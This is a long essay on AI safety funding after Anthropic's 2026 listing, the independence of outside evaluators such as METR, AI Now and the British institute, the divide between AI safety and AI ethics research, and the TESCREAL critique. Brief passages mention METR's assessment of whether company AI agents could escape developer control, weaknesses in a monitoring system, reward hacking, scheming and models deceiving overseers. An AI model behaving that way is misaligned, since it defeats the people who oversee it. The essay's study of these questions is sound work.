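Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. A month before the listing, the company pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

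Employees are giving too. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered to match early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of all employees take part in matching. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that, counting all of these promises, Anthropic expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public benefit.

OpenAI began as a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the company and has the power to appoint its board. The stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The foundation has named "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand AI's risks, as a main area for grants. An institute that took such a grant and then tested an OpenAI model would be reporting on its donor's main asset.

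Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the AI companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend around $40 billion annually, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety institutes. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company, and it gives job losses as an example of what the fund might address. Many of the charities preparing for the windfall work on poverty or animals. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a foundation, so the law will not require it to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and will not use its shares for lobbying.

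The sums depend on market prices. In October, Olson and AFP both valued the 5% pledge at $100 billion, on the assumption that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $2 trillion. At the actual listing price, the pledge is worth $75 billion. The $25 billion difference is about 120 times what Coefficient Giving spent on transformative AI in nearly two years.

Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair description of the growth that institutes are planning for, but not of the money already spent. Coefficient Giving made its grant to Redwood a year before Anthropic's listing, and METR also raised its $71 million before the listing. Tying future growth to these valuations creates two problems.

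An institute that relies on one donor can lose its income suddenly. Effective altruist charities lost funding this way in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their main backers, collapsed in fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told Pollard that the movement has learned not to rely on a single donor. But twenty donors who all hold Anthropic shares would be little safer than one, because they would all lose wealth at the same time if the shares fell.

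The other problem is that evaluators who hope for donations from Anthropic shareholders have an incentive to protect the company's share price. If an evaluator finds that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to release, publishing the finding could lower the share price and leave donors with less money to fund next year's work. A donor who gives because she fears such models might welcome the report anyway. The conflict also fades once donors sell their shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, but many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

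Moskovitz was among Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board as a non-voting observer, according to a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). He and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell whether money from those shares pays, or will pay, anyone who evaluates Anthropic. Despite his investment, Moskovitz said of the listing that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

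Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money.

### Four tests of independence

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. One of its conditions was that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, asked whether the forum's own members would qualify. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between billionaires, AI companies, charities and evaluators, and finds that money and staff circulate among them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were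 BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

Bak-Coleman argues that the public has to be able to trust an evaluator's results. METR sets itself much the same standard, requiring its staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew about all their conflicts of interest would trust an assessment materially less. A map of ties cannot show that any evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does.

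An institute may be independent of an AI company in some ways but not others. It may take no money from the company, see what it needs without the company's permission, publish whatever it finds, or employ people whose next job does not depend on the company. AI Now, METR and the British AI Security Institute do well on different criteria.

AI Now has the clearest policy against industry funding. It has refused corporate donations, including from technology companies, since it became independent in mid-2022, according to its website as quoted in Longterm Wiki (2026). But it depends on foundations that joined a coalition because they were already worried about the power of AI companies, and they would have little reason to keep funding AI Now if it came to think that worry was overblown.

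METR takes no money from AI companies either, although they give it large amounts of free model access. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab staff, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. This excludes a large part of the expected windfall, at least directly. But METR does accept grants from pooled funds, so if Anthropic's staff gave to such a fund without choosing the recipients, some of their money could presumably still reach METR.

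Taxes fund the British institute, so it has to please ministers rather than donors. Ministers have already changed its name and remit once. The institute still has some connection to company money, since Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of a £15 million fund for alignment research that it announced in 2025.

The order reverses when the institutes are ranked by their access to AI models. AI Now has no special access to anyone's models and mostly doesn't need it, because it learns from contracts, company filings and people who work with the systems. METR has more access than almost any other outsider. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

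Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has inside the company. A bank cannot remove its supervisors in this way. The British institute's position is between METR's and a bank supervisor's. A company would probably face more political trouble for shutting out a government than for shutting out a charity, but the institute began with no more right of entry than METR has.

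AI Now can publish what it likes because it has not been given confidential information. The British institute's use of colour codes for models shows what a government may have to leave out to keep companies cooperating. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

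METR has provided the best evidence of how such terms work in practice. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project. It offered companies the option of leaving silently. It set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note to readers. In some cases it chose not to make an unflattering claim. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for their information and not for their approval. METR deserves much credit for disclosing all this, which also shows that a company can affect what the public reads without having a veto.

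None of the three institutes has a staff whose careers are fully separate from industry. AI Now's founders were working at Microsoft and Google when they started it. Its current leaders have advised the US Federal Trade Commission, so its staff now move mainly between research and regulation. The British institute hired its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI.

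METR has the closest ties to AI companies and to its funders. Transformer reports that its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired from Coefficient Giving and from Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of the pooled funds that support METR. METR says, in a passage quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it works from a shared building where some company staff also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside.

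People also move from the funders to the companies. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how AI might seek power. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, a move he described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). One career proves nothing about anyone's judgement, but an evaluator who might want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if no one ever mentions the job.

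### What the institutes and their funders reply

Defenders of this system say that donors rarely tell researchers what to find, and critics have so far not produced a case in which a funder dictated a result. METR's trial with programmers is modest evidence for the defenders' view, because many donors to AI safety expect AI to speed up its own development, and METR published a result that pointed against that expectation.

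Donors have more influence over which questions get asked. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the rush into mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, donors could influence the field without anyone altering a finding, because young researchers could see which projects were getting money. The public-interest foundations also choose topics, and Humanity AI publishes its five in advance.

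In reply, Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He is plainly right about the recent past. But governments that can afford chips and data centres can also afford evaluators, so continuing to depend on philanthropy is a political choice.

Evaluators also argue that they need the companies' cooperation to see anything worth reporting. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system were invisible from outside, and an adversary would not have had three weeks of access to it. Anthropic adds that it cannot simply publish everything, since some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but it lends less support to letting the company choose them. METR used to be careful about this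 distinction, saying in an earlier statement that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

There is no agreed way to pay for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out nearly the opposite policy to METR's. Apollo generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay the market rate, as companies pay their accountants. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, turns down other grants from those organisations, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the work. Charging a fee makes the relationship visible, and the income does not depend on the value of a donor's shares, but a client who dislikes a report can hire another evaluator next time.

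Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool that every large developer had to pay into would stop any one of them from rewarding a lenient evaluator, but the evaluator would still need access, which for now only the company being evaluated can grant.

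## How AI safety grew up apart from AI ethics

Staff at AI safety groups such as METR and Redwood and at AI ethics groups such as AI Now and DAIR all look for harms that AI companies might prefer to overlook. But the two fields have different founders, reading lists and ideas of what counts as a result.

Much of AI safety began outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything within reach to do so. Most academics regarded such worries as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

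In 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a trick its designers did not intend. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with turning a philosophical concern into a technical agenda (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025).

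AI ethics developed mostly in universities, and its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to explain failures by looking for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions whose past injustices a system repeats. If software rejects women for engineering jobs, a safety researcher might ask what its training rewarded, and an ethics researcher might ask why the company had hired so few women and why it trusted its old hiring records.

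### Ahmed's four sites

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began to study the people who call their work AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed them for years as a close-knit group at the edges of academic events. When Sam Bankman-Fried started giving them large sums from his cryptocurrency fortune, she wanted to see what effect the money would have. She asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, and they answered that it would at least show how hype spreads. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, but the community kept growing.

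The 2024 paper by Ahmed and her colleagues, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community. A summary for a talk on the research, published by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), lists four sites where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The researchers examined the community's output, including its forums, a careers website and the Future Fund's grants. In a companion study, they asked people who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) what their daily work involves.

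#### Web forums and career advice

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how people join. Many have studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and find a campus group or a forum where others take these worries seriously. Some told her they did not agree with all the ideas of effective altruism but liked the people.

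The careers website 80,000 Hours helps people find jobs in AI safety. It judges causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and it used to argue that AI safety was neglected because hardly anyone worked on preventing extinction, while plenty of people worked on AI ethics. Its job board has listed posts at non-profits, in the British government, and at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed objects that a field with this much money is no longer neglected. Safety spending could still be small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, but that is a weaker claim than the one 80,000 Hours made.

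Training programmes and forums also select people. MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, received about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022, and its admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but to become a member, a researcher has to win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, the larger forum it grew out of. The moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough.

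Some insiders worry about how this recruitment works. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that newcomers can leave a discussion confused and believe its conclusions anyway. The post also considers the reply that people may do useful work without having their own view of why AI safety matters. That is true of most scientific jobs, but it is more of a concern in AI safety because the field's case for funding depends on those conclusions.

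#### Forecasting

Forecasts let people compare and argue about claims that nobody can yet test. A minister can do little with the claim that AI might kill everyone, but a median probability of 5% from a survey of researchers looks like evidence. Ahmed says the AI safety community has built its own polling organisations, whose figures then reach journalists and officials.

Forecasts also guide members' own lives. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The earliest of those deadlines, 2027, has not yet passed.

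#### Research papers

Safety researchers often publish on forums, where readers comment within hours and others start building on the work before any journal has reviewed it. A researcher's standing comes largely from what other members think of her posts.

Grants have brought outsiders into AI safety. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid some computer science professors to skip teaching for a semester, and Ahmed says they saw it as "just a grant" and did not look into the project behind it. She also says that philanthropies helped set up a $20 million grant programme through the National Science Foundation, which gave the subject the standing of an ordinary research topic. Ahmed worries about the ideology behind such money, but she has not shown that it changed what the professors believed. Researchers do not always adopt their funders' aims. Agre, for example, used military money to read phenomenology.

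#### Prize competitions

In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. It also planned to reward work that a panel of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) found informative. The fund's staff resigned when the FTX exchange went bankrupt, and one of them, Nick Beckstead, wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. He suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries.

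A prize pays people to think about a question and certifies the winning answer without a journal. The funder also chooses the question. Open Philanthropy asked when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Entrants could argue for any answer, but there was no prize for showing that the fund should have asked about something else. The town council that Bachrach and Baratz described was similarly free to decide only the questions put before it.

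In the funders' defence, few foundations pay for evidence that their main programme may be based on a mistake. Both contests asked people to challenge views that the funders already held and were spending money on. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament in which superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than AI specialists did.

#### How far the account goes

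Ahmed and her colleagues explain how a small group could come to supply staff and arguments to companies, universities and governments at the same time. But they deliberately left other communities out of their study, so they cannot show which of the features they describe are unique to AI safety. AI ethics also has its own canon, conferences and foundations.

AI ethics researchers also have ways to avoid unfriendly reviewers. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Burrell and Metcalf. In the same issue, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of general AI descends from eugenics. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. She and Metcalf wanted a friendlier venue than the mainstream ones, and safety researchers could give the same reason for their forums.

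Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed in the community she studies were very earnest, and that not all of them believed in longtermism. She agreed with a friend that things could "get really weird really soon," and she did not want to discard everything the community was working on. Her main complaint was that its members rarely say what the world stands to lose if they are wrong.

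### The insularity criticism and the case for speed

In 2025 Transformer published the fullest case that AI safety is too insular. It argued that researchers who live together, date one another and share a few funders can mistake agreement for truth and are slow to hear outside ideas. Its example was mechanistic interpretability, where specialists in language processing complained that newcomers ignored the mainstream conferences and "rediscovered" existing methods.

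Transformer also quoted researchers who compared work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those scientists badly wanted the apes to talk, and they read too much into gestures that often copied the trainers'. The researchers warned that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. They asked for stricter methods because they took the danger seriously.

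People inside the field had made similar complaints earlier. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which eight called the field too insular. Two of them said colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important". Another two wanted more contact with universities, and two more said people trained in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines. One of these, Gillian Hadfield, pointed out that social scientists would reject the idea of a fixed list of "human values" to put into a machine, because norms arise from how people deal with one another.

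Eight of 17 is a high number, since the interviewer did not ask everyone about the criticism and counted only those who raised it. But the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and could not get anyone from Yudkowsky's institute, so the share is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Defenders reply that slow review would make the work useless. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is often poor, too. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews, which ICML has publicly condemned. Researchers throughout machine learning post their papers online first, so most people have seen the important ones by the time of a conference. Forum discussions can be detailed, and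 anyone can read them for free.

Readers commenting on Transformer also said the picture was several years out of date. One said that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference. Another said that the field no longer recruits mainly among effective altruists, and that one training organisation advertises on LinkedIn. A third argued that excellence requires some insularity, and compared the complaint to asking athletes to carry weights so that they would be no fitter than anyone else. The commenters gave no evidence and most have a stake in the matter, but the claim about MATS scholars is easy to check, and it fits the large number of safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found in conference proceedings.

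Defenders of publishing outside the usual venues are right that it is faster. They are less convincing about who reads the work, because a researcher can post a result immediately and still send it to strangers for criticism later. Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual venues. Only one, that they were too busy, had anything to do with speed. The others were that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

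The forum work is not necessarily worse, though two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was, on average, because it gets less review. Outside specialists could test this by grading a sample of forum posts and conference papers on the same topics without knowing where each came from.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between the fields by looking at who co-authors papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues, including large conferences such as NeurIPS and the specialist conferences FAccT and AIES. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a Google language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

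Papers with only safety terms counted as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest (9.5%) as mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27% were safety authors, 22% ethics authors and 51% mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is about homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people in the same group. If authors from the three groups had paired at random, about 38% of links would have done so. About 7% would have joined two safety authors (0.27 × 0.27), 5% two ethics authors and 26% two mixed authors. With only the safety and ethics authors included, the groups would make up 55% and 45% of the total, and the figure would be about 51%.

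The 51% baseline seems closer to the right one because Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stayed within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within ethics. If there are 100 links between safety authors, the first percentage implies 36 links between safety and ethics, and the second implies 77 links within ethics. So 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, stay within a group. That total allows for no third group.

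An author who has used only safety terms cannot have written a paper with one who has used only ethics terms, because the terms in a joint paper count for both. Yet about 17% of the links cross between the groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some of the 51% of authors with mixed labels to a side. They don't explain how. Their statement that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" therefore cannot be right.

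Some of the homophily also comes from the way authors are labelled. Each label is based on the words in an author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label. A comparison with random labels does not correct for this. A better comparison would apply the same method to two neighbouring fields that nobody considers hostile to each other, such as computer vision and language processing.

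The placement of some terms is also debatable. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, although many ethics researchers study whether a rejected loan applicant can get an explanation. "Misinformation" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list, although safety researchers work on both.

Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, which they take as a sign that the connections are fragile. But the table behind this claim counts authors, not papers, and shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, and this one would depend on them almost as much if there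 were no divide between the fields.

By another of their measures, the gap appears even smaller. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. That is below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. On average, an ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a safety author than to another ethics author, probably because ethics research is spread across many small groups.

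The separation is probably real, since 83% is far above 51% and anyone who attends the conferences can see it. The study is less reliable on how deep the separation goes. It also omits the forums, as well as the law and social science journals where many ethics researchers publish.

### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers can read and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers in each field say about the other. For AI ethics, they took every paper from FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. In total they had 3,555 papers, 19 of which they could not get in full.

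A language model from OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, or how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions. The other was for integration, or how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or more counted as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
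|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions those tensions. Someone who audits a city's welfare software has no reason to discuss reward hacking. Most papers in any field ignore neighbouring fields, and without a comparison to other fields, nobody can say whether 95.4% is high.

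Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field (40% against 25%), but most of their mentions were superficial. This pattern fits the complaint that safety researchers acknowledge ethics only in passing, but it also fits the simpler explanation that whichever field has more money and attention tends to attract more criticism.

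The small counts depend heavily on the language model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found the explanations justified. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scores.

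They also checked only 100 of the papers the model had labeled disengaged. If 2% of all the disengaged papers were mislabeled, about 67 more papers would belong in the rare modes, which now hold 163. The share of disengaged papers would fall only to about 93%, so the main finding would hold, but the comparisons between modes might not. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, where one would expect to find many bridging papers.

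### Whether the fields should merge

Both pairs of researchers want more cooperation but disagree about how much. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to become one discipline. They propose tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get past its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. Finally, they want each field to borrow the other's methods. For example, ethics auditors could use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models, and safety researchers could ask the public which values a model should follow instead of assuming an answer.

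AI safety and AI ethics share some problems. Researchers in both fields need to know why a model gave a particular answer, whether to help someone appeal a decision or to catch a model deceiving its overseers. They also want outside audits and distrust benchmarks whose makers never defined what they were measuring. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, said in *Big Picture AI Safety* that getting a language model to stop saying toxic things is a great test of whether anyone can align it. The interviewer compared the two camps to environmentalists who care most about birds and those who care most about sea levels. Their priorities differ, but they have far more in common with each other than with oil companies.

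The best argument for the two fields working together is that a safeguard developed in one can cause the harm studied in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language also biased models against marginalised groups. If a safety team had measured only toxicity, it would have judged these methods a success, and an ethics team that joined after release could only have documented the harm.

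The two fields have so far cooperated little on technical questions. Researchers who cross between them mostly discuss whose values a model should have. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, recommend that the two communities work together on particular problems, but do not ask them to merge. They give several reasons for caution. Groups with different assumptions notice different things, and a forced synthesis could weaken both. Some disagreements are about values, and shared data will not settle them. Confrontation can also be useful because it makes people defend assumptions that their friends never question.

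Unequal funding is another reason for caution about merging the fields. If they merged while Redwood could receive a grant 72 times the size of DAIR's, the people with the larger budgets would probably choose most of the research questions. Roytburg and Miller blame separate funding for some of the divide, but it also protects the smaller field. Joint projects with their own budgets would carry less of this risk than a joint discipline.

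Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, suggest changing the definition of AI safety. They consider counting a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this definition, Buolamwini and Gebru were doing AI safety when they measured racial bias in face recognition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers drifted away from this idea by describing their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and that this was a mistake. They would have people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whatever field it comes from.

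This definition would remove a bad reason for ignoring someone's work, but a funder who accepted it would still have to choose between preventing a small chance of enormous harm and preventing a smaller but certain one. It would also leave out questions that don't start from harm, such as whether a few companies should own a technology that everyone depends on, even if it works well. Some people would not want the label. Ahmed told Overthink that treating AI ethics and AI safety as opposites had never made sense to her, because many people who study AI's effects on work and politics, including her, don't say they work on AI ethics either.

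## The argument that the pursuit of general AI descends from eugenics

In a 2024 *First Monday* paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued that companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes largely from a group of movements with roots in eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Their argument also applies to much of the AI safety field, because many of the same people built both the field and the companies.

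Gebru and Torres call the movements TESCREAL, after their initials. Torres explained at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence* that they needed an acronym because they kept having to list every movement after people's names. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to the paper, describes the seven roughly as follows:

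| Movement | What it holds | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and much longer-lived | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon surpass people and transform the world | Ray Kurzweil |
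| Cosmism | Humanity's digital descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism (the community around LessWrong) | People can train themselves to reason with less bias | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with limited resources | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

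The argument has five steps:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected to it.
2. The same people and organisations turn up in several of the movements.
3. The movements share the eugenicists' high regard for measured intelligence and their hope of a perfected world.
4. People with these beliefs founded and funded the companies that are trying to build AGI.
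5. Those companies build systems meant to do everything, which nobody can test properly, and marginalised groups suffer most of the harm.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of pursuing general AI. According to Jaiswal (2025), their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics.

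### From eugenics to transhumanism

Francis Galton argued in 1869 that ability is inherited, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and called this belief transhumanism. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. Its supporters say they would leave the choice to individuals, but Torres doubts that this would stay voluntary in practice.

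The link through Huxley is well supported, and eugenicists and transhumanists share the aim of improving human beings. But California's programme was wrong above all because of what it did to people without their consent, and a woman who wants a brain implant for herself imposes nothing on anyone else.

The step from transhumanism to AGI is weaker. Gebru said she saw a direct link when she read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007 and which aimed at "transhuman AGI". But the 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field already expressed the hope of building machines capable of the most advanced human thought. It came two years before Huxley's essay and 33 years before the Extropians formed the first organised group of modern transhumanists. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that other writers have found eugenic undertones among the people who coined the term AI, such as John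 McCarthy. That would be a separate line of descent that did not depend on the seven movements.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about utopia and apocalypse to early and mid-20th-century arguments in Christian theology. The post may be right about where the language came from, but that has no bearing on whether Gebru and Torres's argument is correct.

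### One ideology or several

Bostrom is the best example of overlap between these movements. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres also calls him a close colleague of Goertzel. Yudkowsky has a similar record. He was an Extropian and founded LessWrong and an institute devoted to the singularity.

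Most members of these movements are not like Bostrom. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Against TESCREALISM* that neither they nor most effective altruists they know could say what roughly half of the movements are. The blogger also objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, made a similar objection from the left. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accept some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elite but say that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They also worry that condemning all seven discourages the left from thinking about new technology. Both criticized the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

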